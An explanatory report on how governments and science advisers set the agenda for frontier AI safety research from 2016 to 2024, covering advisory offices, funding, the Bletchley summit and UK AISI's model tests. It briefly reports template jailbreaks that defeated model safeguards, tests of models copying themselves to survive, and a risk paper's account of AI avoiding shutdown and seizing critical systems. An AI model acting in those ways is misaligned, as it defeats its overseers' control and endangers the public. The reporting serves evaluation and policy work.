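# How National Science Advisers and Governments Set the Agenda for Frontier AI Safety Research

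## Who advises governments on science, and how they influence research

National science advisers are officials who bring scientific evidence to a head of government or a government department. Since 2023, several of them, along with the ministries that hold public research budgets, have turned to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI systems and carry out or fund research on their risks. Many of the researchers who study those risks work in universities, non-profit organisations and AI companies. Governments cannot simply tell these researchers what to study, but they can ask them for evidence, fund them, hire them or give them access to models and computers. Doing so affects the field's research agenda, which is the set of questions researchers are asked, paid or equipped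 to answer.

Much of the research falls under alignment, interpretability or evaluation. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI model and why it gives the outputs it does. Evaluations are structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do, such as how much it helps someone planning a cyber attack.

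### Advice for policy, and policy for science

Governments make policy for science and also use science advice to make policy. The Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks distinguished the two in *Knowledge and Action* (1973), an essay for the journal *Daedalus*. Brooks asked how to organise, staff and direct the search for knowledge to make the most progress with a given supply of people and materials, which is the question of policy for science. Brooks also asked how to connect knowledge, including what researchers are still looking for, to the needs of people who must decide or act, which is the question of science advice for policy.

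Ministers ask for scientific advice on questions such as whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. They also make policy for science, for example by deciding how many machine learning fellowships the state will fund. In frontier AI, a request for advice can quickly become a research programme, because often nobody knows the answer yet and the obvious next step is to pay someone to find it.

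### The offices

Britain has had a Government Chief Scientific Adviser since 1966, when Harold Wilson appointed the zoologist Solly Zuckerman. The post has no basis in statute, according to the Institute for Government's explainer *Government chief scientific adviser*. Its holder, currently Angela McLean, advises the prime minister and Cabinet. John Beddington, who held it from 2008 to 2013, called it "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion". McLean also leads the Government Office for Science, which is administratively part of a ministry but, according to its *About us* page, operationally independent.

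Most British departments have a chief scientific adviser, usually a distinguished scientist or engineer from outside the civil service. The government's *Guidance for government Chief Scientific Advisers and their Officials*, last updated in March 2025, attributes these advisers' authority to their knowledge, their standing among scientists and their ability to bring respected people together. Some manage a departmental science budget; at a minimum, the department consults them on its research spending. McLean's role in spending is similarly modest. A department should consult her and the Treasury if it departs significantly from its planned research expenditure.

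India's equivalent is the Principal Scientific Adviser, whose office was created in November 1999 and has been under the Cabinet Secretariat since 2018. The post is somewhat more operational than the British one. Besides advising the prime minister and cabinet, the office formulates and coordinates large cross-ministry scientific missions, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *About Office of PSA*. The adviser also chairs the prime minister's advisory council on science, technology and innovation, according to *Office of Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA)* on India's government science portal. Ajay Kumar Sood still held the post in late October 2026, according to *PM Modi's vision essential for science and technology growth* (2026), an IANS news agency report on a speech.

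In the United States the nearest counterpart is the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July 2026 hearing, describes the arrangement. The president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. Some presidents have also appointed the director Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a post that needs no confirmation and allows for confidential advice. Michael Kratsios holds both posts. OSTP is small, with a budget of about $8 million and an estimated 33 full-time posts in the 2026 fiscal year. In the same year Congress gave about $8.8 billion to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of American university research. The director influences research spending by signing an annual memorandum,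 issued jointly by OSTP and the president's budget office, that lists the research federal agencies should favour in their budget requests, whereas the British adviser issues no such document.

In countries with a science ministry, that ministry holds the research budget. Britain's was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the prime minister broke it up. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, most of its science work moved to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), while AI strategy and the country's AI safety institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The prime minister also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government, chaired by Patrick Vallance, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser (Civil Service World, *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, 2026). Different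 ministers now oversee Britain's research budget and its main body for frontier AI safety, which used to be in the same department. The United States has no single science ministry. Congress funds separate agencies, including NSF.

Ministries rarely pick research projects themselves. They give money to an arm's-length funder, a public body that chooses projects without ministers' approval. In Britain the largest is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together seven research councils, the innovation agency Innovate UK, and Research England, which funds universities.

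AI safety institutes are newer than the other offices and harder to classify, because they advise governments, fund research and run experiments. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a 2023 government team, and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and is considerably smaller. The administration's request for fiscal year 2027 would raise the center's budget by about $16 million, to $27 million.

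### The Haldane principle

Britain has long argued over how far ministers may direct research. The debate centres on the Haldane principle, named after R. B. Haldane's 1918 report on the machinery of government. In its popular form, the principle holds that scientists, rather than politicians, should decide how to spend research money. The astronomer Martin Rees defended it in a column for Research Professional News, *The importance and limits of the Haldane principle* (2015), arguing that researchers' peers are best placed to judge which work deserves support. He added that the freedom to choose one's own questions helps draw good people to universities, and that a country which took it away would lose them to others.

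The version in British law is narrower. Section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines the principle as the view that decisions on individual research proposals are best taken after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. The definition does not cover the choice of subjects or the size of the budget. Section 101 lets the minister decide how much money to give UKRI and on what terms, and section 102 requires UKRI to follow ministerial directions. When using these powers, the minister must "have regard to" the principle, which means weighing it but not necessarily following it.

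Richard Jones, a physicist and then a pro vice-chancellor at the University of Sheffield, criticised the draft law in *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle*, a post on the blog Soft Machines. Jones pointed out that ministers were promising to strengthen the principle, but the bill did not mention it and allowed the minister to give UKRI directions. The definition in section 103 resolved the first complaint but left the power of direction in place. Times Higher Education's *Is the Haldane Principle obsolete?* later reported that Jones supports the principle but wants greater clarity about it.

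A British minister can direct UKRI to fund AI safety without breaching the principle, provided that expert reviewers then choose among the proposals. UKRI's *Our relationship with the government* describes its funding decisions as independent in this sense. The statutory duty applies only to the minister's grants and directions to UKRI, so when a safety institute inside a government department awards grants, any use of independent reviewers is voluntary.

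Kratsios and Vought (2026) argued in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, the American budget memorandum of July 2026, that peer review by consensus is good at advancing established lines of inquiry but poor at recognising risky ideas or ideas that fall between disciplines. Among other remedies, they suggested "golden tickets" that would let a single reviewer recommend a proposal the panel might reject. Their objection has some force for frontier AI safety, a young field with few senior people to sit on panels. It supports choosing reviewers differently, but gives little support to letting ministers choose projects.

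### Five levers

The cheapest way for a government to influence research is to commission a review of the evidence. For example, the Government Office for Science produces Rapid Technology Assessments to inform strategy and policy decisions. Such reviews do not fund experiments, so any effect they have on researchers comes from showing them what officials believe and which gaps officials have noticed.

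Some advisers go further and write budget priorities. In September 2025, Vought and Kratsios (2025) told American agencies in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* to emphasise the interpretability and controllability of AI systems, their robustness against attack, and better methods of AI evaluation. McKenzie and Zhang (2025) noted in *FYI science policy briefs* that the memorandum would not directly influence federal spending. The following year's version dropped the interpretability and evaluation items. British departments publish Areas of Research Interest, which are lists of questions they would like academics to help answer. These lists can lead to paid commissions, but academics are free to ignore them.

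Grants reach researchers directly. UK AISI can award more than £15 million to outside teams, and applicants to a body of this kind must propose work that bears on the risks of advanced AI. The money gives a laboratory that might otherwise have worked on, say, medical imaging a reason to change direction, but for a laboratory already working on alignment, it may only replace money from another funder.

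Governments can also do the research in-house, with access that most academics lack. UK AISI can test leading models before their developers release them, and companies also let it see something of how they develop their systems. It has priority on public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. A university group could design an equally good test but have no unreleased model to run it on. However, companies grant much of this access, so the government only partly controls this means of influencing research.

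The oldest way advisers influence research is by convening scientists. In a British emergency, the ministers' crisis committee can ask the Government Chief Scientific Adviser to convene the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, whose membership changes with the problem. Security clearance limits who can attend. According to the Institute for Government, the adviser had to rely on a smaller circle of cleared experts after the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. Questions about AI and weapons raise the same problem, because officials may be unable to share intelligence with the academics who know most about a model.

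### Commissioned assessment and independent research

Researchers control some of the resulting work more than the rest. They have the least control over commissioned assessments, which are tests or evidence reviews done at a government's request and to its terms of reference. They have the most in independent academic research, where they decide the questions, the methods and what to publish, whoever pays. A professor's project is close to the independent end if the professor devised it, even if a UKRI grant funds it entirely with public money. Research funded under a call on a set theme is nearer the middle. So is a study that a safety institute's scientists devise themselves and publish in the ordinary way, since they work for the government and the model they test may belong to a company with secrets to protect.

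Position on the scale does not indicate quality. Britain's departmental advisers agreed in 2018 to apply the principles of the national concordat on research integrity to their departments' own research, and under the official guidance, government-funded science must meet the same standards as academic work. The difference lies in who chooses the question. Ministers can commission an assessment to answer their question in time for a decision, while independent researchers may spend years on a question no minister asked, including how good the government's own tests are.

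### How to tell whether a government has had influence

Governments announce research priorities more often than they change research. The first step is to name a priority in a document, such as the American memorandum of September 2025. The next is to fund it, and a budget request provides no money until Congress appropriates it. The budget request that would more than double US CAISI's funding would also cut NSF's from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to the House Science Committee briefing. NSF was the largest federal funder of university research in computer and information sciences in 2024. If Congress agreed to both changes, the government would test more models itself but fund much less academic computer science.

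The third step, projects that would not otherwise exist, is harder to establish. Researchers are good at describing work they already planned to do in the terms of the latest call for funding, so no one can tell from a list of funded projects alone how many would have gone ahead anyway. Better evidence comes from people who entered the field because of a grant, or from experiments that needed access only a government could arrange.

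The last step is to produce results that others use. UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so that outside researchers can build on it. The published code is an output of the institute, but influence in the fullest sense begins when a laboratory with no obligation to the British government uses Inspect to run its own tests.

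## From general research plans to the Bletchley summit, 2016 to 2023

### What advisers believed in 2016

Government science advisers were writing about AI years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2016 the British government's science office published an introduction to AI for officials, and its American counterpart published a research plan that included safety.

The Government Office for Science's *Artificial intelligence* grew out of a seminar on legal and ethical issues at the British Academy in February 2016. Mark Walport, then Government Chief Scientific Adviser, chaired the seminar with Mark Sedwill, the most senior official at the Home Office, and both signed the report's introduction. Their list of challenges began with the effect on privacy and consent when organisations apply machine learning to growing stores of personal data, and with accountability for decisions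 that software makes or informs. As an example of bias, they imagined a university that trains an algorithm on its past admissions decisions and so repeats the prejudices of earlier admissions staff. They also discussed jobs, on which forecasters disagreed. Deloitte expected automation to affect 35% of British jobs within 10 to 20 years, while the OECD considered only 10% at risk.

The report focused mainly on organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. Walport and Sedwill mentioned several possible remedies, including an ombudsman and certification for people who create algorithms, but adopted none as policy. Their discussion of research mostly described what computer scientists were already doing to make algorithms easier to audit.

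The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) addressed what the government should fund. John Holdren, President Obama's OSTP director, chaired the council, which the White House uses to coordinate science policy across federal agencies. One of the council's subcommittees ordered the plan in June 2016, and a task force of agency scientists wrote it. Lynne Parker of NSF and Jason Matheny, who ran the research agency of the American intelligence services, co-chaired the task force. The subcommittee told the task force to concentrate on work that industry was unlikely to pay for.

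The fourth of the plan's seven strategies was to ensure that AI systems are safe and secure. The task force gave four reasons why this would be difficult. A system might meet conditions that its designers never considered. If it kept learning after release, its behaviour might become hard to predict. The goals a programmer wrote down might differ from the ones they had in mind, and the system's performance might depend on how its users reacted. The task force therefore called for research on explaining AI systems' results, verifying that the systems meet their specifications, and protecting them from attack.

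It also included a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The task force wrote that AI systems might one day make substantial changes to their own software. It wanted researchers to develop ways to confine such systems during evaluation, infer what users value, and check that a system's behaviour still matched its designers' original goals.

These ideas came largely from outside government. The task force cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers from Google, OpenAI and universities had published a few months earlier, and a list of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, whom the British government chose as an adviser in 2023, co-wrote the first paper. Obama did not treat the long-term questions as pressing. He told Wired magazine, in an interview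 quoted in Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI*, that most people were worrying about their jobs rather than about a "singularity", the point at which machines escape human control.

Later administrations kept the safety strategy. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology official, explained in the opening letter of the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) that the plan set an expectation for agencies' AI research as a whole and did not define research agendas for individual agencies. The council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reaffirmed all eight strategies of the 2019 version and added a ninth. Such plans let an agency cite safety as a national priority when it wanted to start a programme, but did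 not oblige it to start one.

### From plan to grants

NSF opened a programme devoted to AI safety in February 2023. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $20 million over two years for about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. A "learning-enabled system" is one that contains machine learning, such as a self-driving car that uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians.

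Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, why it mattered, and under what conditions it would hold. They also had to propose a way to measure how safe the system was and a rigorous test of that method. For example, a team working on a delivery robot might define a minimum distance from pedestrians, specify the weather and traffic in which the robot would keep to it, and check the claim in simulation. Teams seeking the larger grants also had to experiment on a real system.

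These conditions ruled out much ordinary machine learning research. NSF would not fund proposals that improved safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy. It also excluded work on defending systems against attackers. The 2016 plan had put that work under the same strategy as safety, but NSF already supported it through a cybersecurity programme.

NSF had two private partners, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant, a quarter of the planned budget, as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The partners could observe the review process and read anonymised reviews, but NSF ran the review and chose the winners. The partners' staff could not take part in any proposal.

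The partners had more chance to influence the call's subject, which NSF described as building on the three organisations' joint goals. The call listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central worry of alignment researchers, among the behaviours that developers must prevent. It also suggested that some projects might need new methods for reverse-engineering the internal logic of learned models, which is close to a definition of interpretability.

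NSF (2023) announced the first awards, $10.9 million for 11 projects, on 31 October, the day before Britain's AI safety summit opened. According to NSF's descriptions, most of the projects concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or methods for controlling machines that learn by trial and error. A Harvard project on generative AI such as ChatGPT was one of the few to deal directly with the kind of model the summit would discuss.

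The grant-holders' backgrounds help explain this. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur et al., 2025) records that most of them came from control theory, computer-controlled physical systems, or formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove that software behaves as specified. Researchers in these fields had studied the safety of aircraft and robots for decades. Many of them would probably have worked on machines with learned components anyway.

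The workshop, held in Philadelphia in February 2025, is better evidence that the programme had an effect. Its organisers invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory to meet the grant-holders. The resulting agenda included attacks on AI agents, the safety of models that reason at length before answering, and the use of interpretability to defend language models. Alur and colleagues also argued that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, and that this makes it a good subject for publicly funded academics. The 2016 plan had made much the same case for public investment.

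In July 2024 NITRD, the federal body that coordinates computing research, listed Safe Learning-Enabled Systems under the safety and security strategy in its *2020–2024 Progress Report*. Officials therefore counted the programme as a result of the plan. But the plan did not necessarily cause it, because NSF started the programme more than six years after the first plan, when it also had a private partner willing to pay.

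### Vallance's review of digital regulation

In early 2023, the most prominent advice on AI from a Government Chief Scientific Adviser in Britain concerned growth. Jeremy Hunt, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had commissioned a review of the rules for emerging technologies in autumn 2022. Patrick Vallance, both chief scientific adviser and National Technology Adviser, restated the request in a letter to Hunt dated 17 February 2023. Hunt wanted ways to regulate technology that would attract investment and help British businesses grow.

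The review's first report, on digital technologies, appeared on 15 March 2023, a day after OpenAI released GPT-4. The UK Government's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2023) names two people who helped Vallance: Priya Lakhani and Matt Clifford, an investor who also chaired the research funding agency ARIA. Vallance (2023) put overlapping and contradictory regulators first among the problems. He reported that industry thought it riskier to regulate emerging digital technologies too early than too late. Companies had also told him that Britain had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places to build foundational AI companies.

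Vallance first recommended a "sandbox" in which several regulators would let companies test AI products on real customers under supervision, with some rules relaxed and no risk of fines. He wanted it running within six months. His second recommendation was that the government settle how copyright law applied to generative AI. He favoured letting developers mine publicly available text and images to train their models, while enforcing copyright on what the models produced. He also recommended labels for images that AI had generated or altered.

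The government accepted all nine recommendations. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, was pleased that they included several of its members' requests. This overlap makes it difficult to separate Vallance's advice from what industry was asking for, but it does not prove that he took his conclusions from industry, since he had consulted regulators and academics as well as companies.

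The review offered little to researchers who studied the risks of AI, because Hunt had asked about growth. Other ministers soon became interested in risk. Later in March the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote to a forum of four digital regulators about the proposed sandbox. Donelan (2023) also suggested using the forum's work on future technologies to help the government assess emerging risks and opportunities, and gave large language models as an example.

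### The Frontier AI Taskforce

In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and Donelan announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. This was roughly six times NSF's two-year safety budget. The taskforce was originally meant to help Britain build and adopt such models as well as to make them safe. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. He was a technology investor who had warned in the Financial Times that companies were racing towards "God-like AI".

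Research on risk soon became the taskforce's main work. The government added "Frontier" to the taskforce's name on 7 September, the same day the taskforce's first progress report was published. In the report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its mission from Sunak was to build a team inside government that could evaluate risks at the frontier of AI. The report put cyber attacks and biological threats first. Hogarth argued that a neutral body had to develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework".

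The progress report named seven members of an expert advisory board. Three were national security officials: Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; and Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team before founding a research non-profit. Another member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Clifford was the board's vice-chair and one of Sunak's two representatives for the coming summit.

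Van Someren's place gave a government scientist a formal role in the taskforce, but he was one of several advisers and his brief was security. Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and Donelan. Financially, the taskforce was part of DSIT and followed the department's normal controls.

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, Hogarth counted more than 50 years of combined experience among the taskforce's researchers, up from Rajkumar's three. That is a rough measure of ability, but the recruits included well-known academics. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director and kept his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge, who led a group working on deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research programme before the summit.

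The taskforce also enlisted outside organisations. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could copy themselves and survive without human help, agreed to assess risks from models slightly more advanced than those then available. The security company Trail of Bits worked on cyber risks. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project joined temporarily to develop tests of AI's effects on society. Other partners included the think tank RAND, the research group Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety.

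Several of these groups already studied extreme risks from AI, so the government was adopting their research agenda at least as much as it was setting one. But it could offer them resources that were otherwise hard to get. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised the taskforce deep access to their models, and the prime minister's data science team was helping to provide computing power. Rajkumar, Gal and Krueger spent part of 2023 working for the government. The institute that replaced the taskforce at the end of the year took this approach much further.

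### The Government Office for Science on future risks

Angela McLean succeeded Vallance as Government Chief Scientific Adviser in April 2023. Her office, the Government Office for Science, spent the next six months consulting more than 50 experts about where frontier AI might lead. It published the result, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), on 25 October, a week before the summit, with a notice that it was not a statement of government policy.

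The paper predicted that future systems would pose the same kinds of risk as existing ones, but on a larger scale. It listed disinformation first, then cyber attacks and fraud, easier access to harmful information, and harmful or biased decisions. It concluded that frontier models would almost certainly become more capable within a few years, but that it was unclear which abilities would appear or when. It noted that the agents of 2023, such as AutoGPT, tried to complete multi-step tasks by themselves but often got stuck in a loop.

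The paper's most quoted passage concerned human extinction or something close to it. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled, but added that many experts considered this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, AI systems would have to outpace the measures designed to contain them, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. A threat that the evidence does not rule out may still be very improbable. City AM, a London newspaper, put the possibility in its headline and attributed it to "No10", the prime minister's office, though its article also reported the experts' doubts.

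The authors were similarly careful about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that can match humans across a wide range of tasks. The experts they interviewed predicted dates for its arrival ranging from 2025 to 2070, or thought it would never arrive. The authors warned that many of those who predicted it soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent experts usually could not examine how the models worked. The authors preferred to discuss particular capabilities, since a model could be dangerous without being an AGI.

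The part of the paper most useful to researchers described what nobody could yet measure. Developers disclosed little about their training data, experts disagreed about how to track progress, and evaluation tools were limited. There were no universally agreed measures of especially dangerous or helpful characteristics. The paper included no funding to develop such measures, but the taskforce was already recruiting people to work on the problem.

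The paper also described five scenarios for 2030, ranging from "AI Disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge". They differed in how capable AI had become, who owned and could use it, how well safety measures worked, how the public felt about AI and the state of world politics. They were meant to let officials check whether a policy would work in more than one future. The fuller version, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report (Annex C)*, did not become public until April 2025.

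Officials used the scenarios more than outside researchers could have in the meantime. *AI Scenarios 2030*, a 2026 update from McLean's Government Office for Science, reported wide use and regular demand across government. The office revised the set because AI capabilities, investment and use had grown so much, and because geopolitics had shifted. The most dramatic-sounding of the five new scenarios is "Take-Off".

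### The summit and the dispute over which harms to discuss

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, attended with company leaders, researchers and some civil society groups.

McLean's office had written one of three background papers for the summit. DSIT wrote the main discussion paper, which covered current capabilities and highlighted misuse, harms to society and loss of control. The discussion paper's outside reviewers included Bengio and Christiano, both advisers to the taskforce, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI (UK Government, 2023). The third paper, the UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew partly on intelligence assessments.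 It warned that synthetic media could erode trust in government and that physical risks would rise as AI became part of critical infrastructure.

The summit's focus was narrower. The UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* announced that the summit would concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, such as criminals or terrorists using advanced systems, and on the possibility that people might lose control of such systems.

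The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and the campaign group Connected by Data coordinated an open letter to Sunak on 30 October, signed by more than 100 organisations and individuals. The signatories complained that the summit concentrated on speculation about remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to influence the rules. They wrote that AI was already harming people, for example when an algorithm fired a worker or a lender profiled an applicant by postcode. They also objected that the summit had excluded the workers and communities most affected by AI.

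The organisers agreed that AI had wider effects on society, including bias, misinformation and disruption to jobs, but their introduction to the summit argued that existing international discussions and national policies were better suited to dealing with them. One of the four discussions of risk on the first day still covered harms to society, including bias and election interference. The Government Office for Science had given a similar reason for its choice of subject. It considered today's harms very important but left them to the many good publications that already covered them. It also thought that reducing risks from current frontier models would be good preparation for some future ones.

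The organisers could reasonably argue that no other international meeting dealt with loss of control. Their case was weaker on present harms at home, because the government's plan of March 2023 had left these to existing regulators and proposed no new law. The critics separated present harms from speculative ones too sharply. Criminals were already using AI for fraud, and the government's concern about cyber attacks was partly that AI would make such existing crimes easier. The critics' complaint about who attended does not depend on that distinction, and one discussion of social harms did not answer it.

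The choice of harms mattered for research as well as diplomacy. The taskforce was hiring people to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and these specialists do not usually study how employers use simpler software to dismiss staff. Apart from its work with the Collective Intelligence Project, most of the outside help it announced in September concerned security or catastrophic risk.

The summit also influenced research by bringing people together. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building AI systems whose safety can be checked against a mathematical model of the world and a precise statement of what counts as safe. Four of its authors, David Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, wrote in the acknowledgements that they discovered at Bletchley how similar their research agendas were, and that this was a key cause of the paper. They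 had developed their ideas before the summit, and acknowledgements tend to be generous, but researchers rarely trace a paper so directly to a government event. The summit's participants also commissioned an international scientific report, with Bengio as chair.

### Whether advisers led or followed

Britain's official science advisers mostly followed others in choosing the subject. Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, more than four months before McLean's office published its paper. He had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May, and their joint statement afterwards listed existential threats among the risks discussed. Many academics were raising the same concern. Later that month, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, joined the company leaders in signing a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI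 to pandemics and nuclear war.

This sequence fits the view that company leaders persuaded the prime minister, but does not prove it. McLean's office had begun its interviews in April, and the American task force had written about self-improving AI in 2016, before Anthropic existed. Researchers had supplied the basic ideas long before, and some of them later founded or joined the companies. By 2023 it was hard to say whether someone like Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and then for a non-profit that tested its models, represented industry or independent research.

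Clifford's career in 2023 shows how much depended on a few people close to Sunak. He contributed to Vallance's review, which treated early regulation as a danger to growth, and within months was helping to organise a summit on the dangers of AI. He was an investor rather than a government scientist. Hogarth had a similar background, and Sunak gave Hogarth far more money to spend on AI research than McLean had.

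McLean's office had more influence over how the government described the evidence. It published the disagreement among experts and warned ministers about the commercial interests behind some predictions, just as Sunak was seeking the companies' cooperation. It could do so partly because, unlike the taskforce, it did not need access to the companies' models.

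## Safety institutes begin to test models and pay for research, 2023 to 2024

In October 2023 the Government Office for Science reported that there were no agreed measures of the most dangerous characteristics of frontier models. Over the following year Britain and the United States set up institutes to develop and apply such measures.

### Two institutes

The Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and Ian Hogarth remained its chair. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, had joined Yarin Gal as research directors. Hogarth also announced an office in San Francisco, where the institute could recruit from the same pool as the AI companies.

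President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and his administration announced the US AI Safety Institute two days later. The institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose scientists keep the country's atomic clocks and write cryptography standards. NIST's director presented the institute as an extension of this work in her testimony to the House science committee, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* (Locascio, 2024). Her reason was that people do not adopt technologies they do not trust.

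The American institute started more slowly. It had no director until February 2024 and published its strategy in May. When the committee's chairman asked why this had taken so long, NIST (2024) answered that the director had needed time to build a team and consult others. NIST said the institute would "pilot" testing before release, which UK AISI had already begun.

### How UK AISI tested a model

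No British law required companies to submit their models for testing. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) relied on companies' agreement at Bletchley that governments should test models before release. The institute reported in early 2024 that it had begun this testing, and in that spring's Budget the Chancellor announced that it had tested a frontier model before the developer deployed it. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network* (2025), Lara Thurnherr of King's College London warned that companies might withhold information from an institute that shared their secrets too widely, particularly if no law compelled them to cooperate.

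In choosing what to test for, the UK AI Safety Institute gave priority to misuse, especially cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, because of the scale of harm they could cause. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* also assigned Summerfield to study AI's effects on individuals and society. Two further areas were models' ability to act without supervision and the strength of the safeguards meant to make them refuse harmful requests.

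The UK AI Security Institute published its first detailed results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, in May 2024. The institute had tested five language models in April, which the report identified only by colour (Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow). The public could already use all five, so the results illustrate the institute's methods but not its access to models before release. Far more capable models have since replaced them, and the scores are now of historical interest.

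For the cyber tests, researchers used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player must find a string of text hidden in a file or on a server. They took 95 public exercises, 83 written for high-school students and 12 for university students, and commissioned 10 new ones that could not have appeared in any model's training data. They connected each model to software that let it run code and edit files, and gave it three attempts at each exercise. The best models solved more than half of the high-school exercises but made little progress on the university ones. They did about as well on the new exercises as on the public ones, so they had probably not memorised the answers.

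The chemistry and biology test consisted of more than 600 unpublished questions. Some imitated confused requests from a novice, and others imitated requests from an expert. People with doctorates or relevant work experience answered the same questions, with web access and up to an hour for each. Most of the models performed about as well as these experts. This comparison was limited because only two or three experts answered the questions in three of the four subject areas. Another model did much of the marking. It rarely accepted an answer that human markers considered wrong, but it agreed with them less often about partly correct answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, its agreement with the human markers was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the human markers themselves.

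Answering questions is also very different from making a weapon, as the institute acknowledged. It was preparing tests of scientific planning and randomised trials to measure how much access to a model improved people's performance.

The researchers tested whether models could act alone by giving them software tasks, graded by how long a skilled engineer would need. The Purple and Blue models completed between 20% and 40% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour. No model finished any task that would take a person more than four hours. The models often made sensible plans for these longer tasks but did not check their work, or failed to correct early mistakes.

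The most worrying results concerned safeguards. When researchers asked harmful questions directly, most models usually refused, although Green complied with up to 28% of one set. The researchers then tried basic attacks, such as inserting the question into a prepared template, using only the standard interface available to any paying developer. Every model they attacked complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. The attacks did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of answers to harmless questions on similar subjects, which suggests that an attacker would have received useful information.

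The institute sent each developer detailed findings about its own model but gave the public only a summary with the companies' names removed. Readers could not tell whose safeguards were weakest, and other scientists could not repeat the tests that used private questions. The institute had good reasons to keep those questions private, since developers might otherwise train on them and some dealt with dangerous subjects. But outsiders therefore had to trust its account, and it was still setting up an external panel to review future publications. The institute did not report whether any developer had changed a model in response, and it warned that its tests could not certify a model as safe or unsafe.

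Besides early access, UK AISI had help from the government's national security specialists. It later named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it to test their most advanced models. The institute said that building the tests had taken thousands of hours.

In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST announced agreements of August 2024 under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. In November the two institutes published results from their joint pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

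### Inspect

UK AISI used Inspect, a program its staff had written, for its April tests and released the code for anyone to use in May. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for having a model attempt them and a rule for scoring the results, and Inspect runs the test and records what happened. Because the test is separate from the model, a researcher can apply it to several companies' models without rewriting it, and colleagues elsewhere can run it too.

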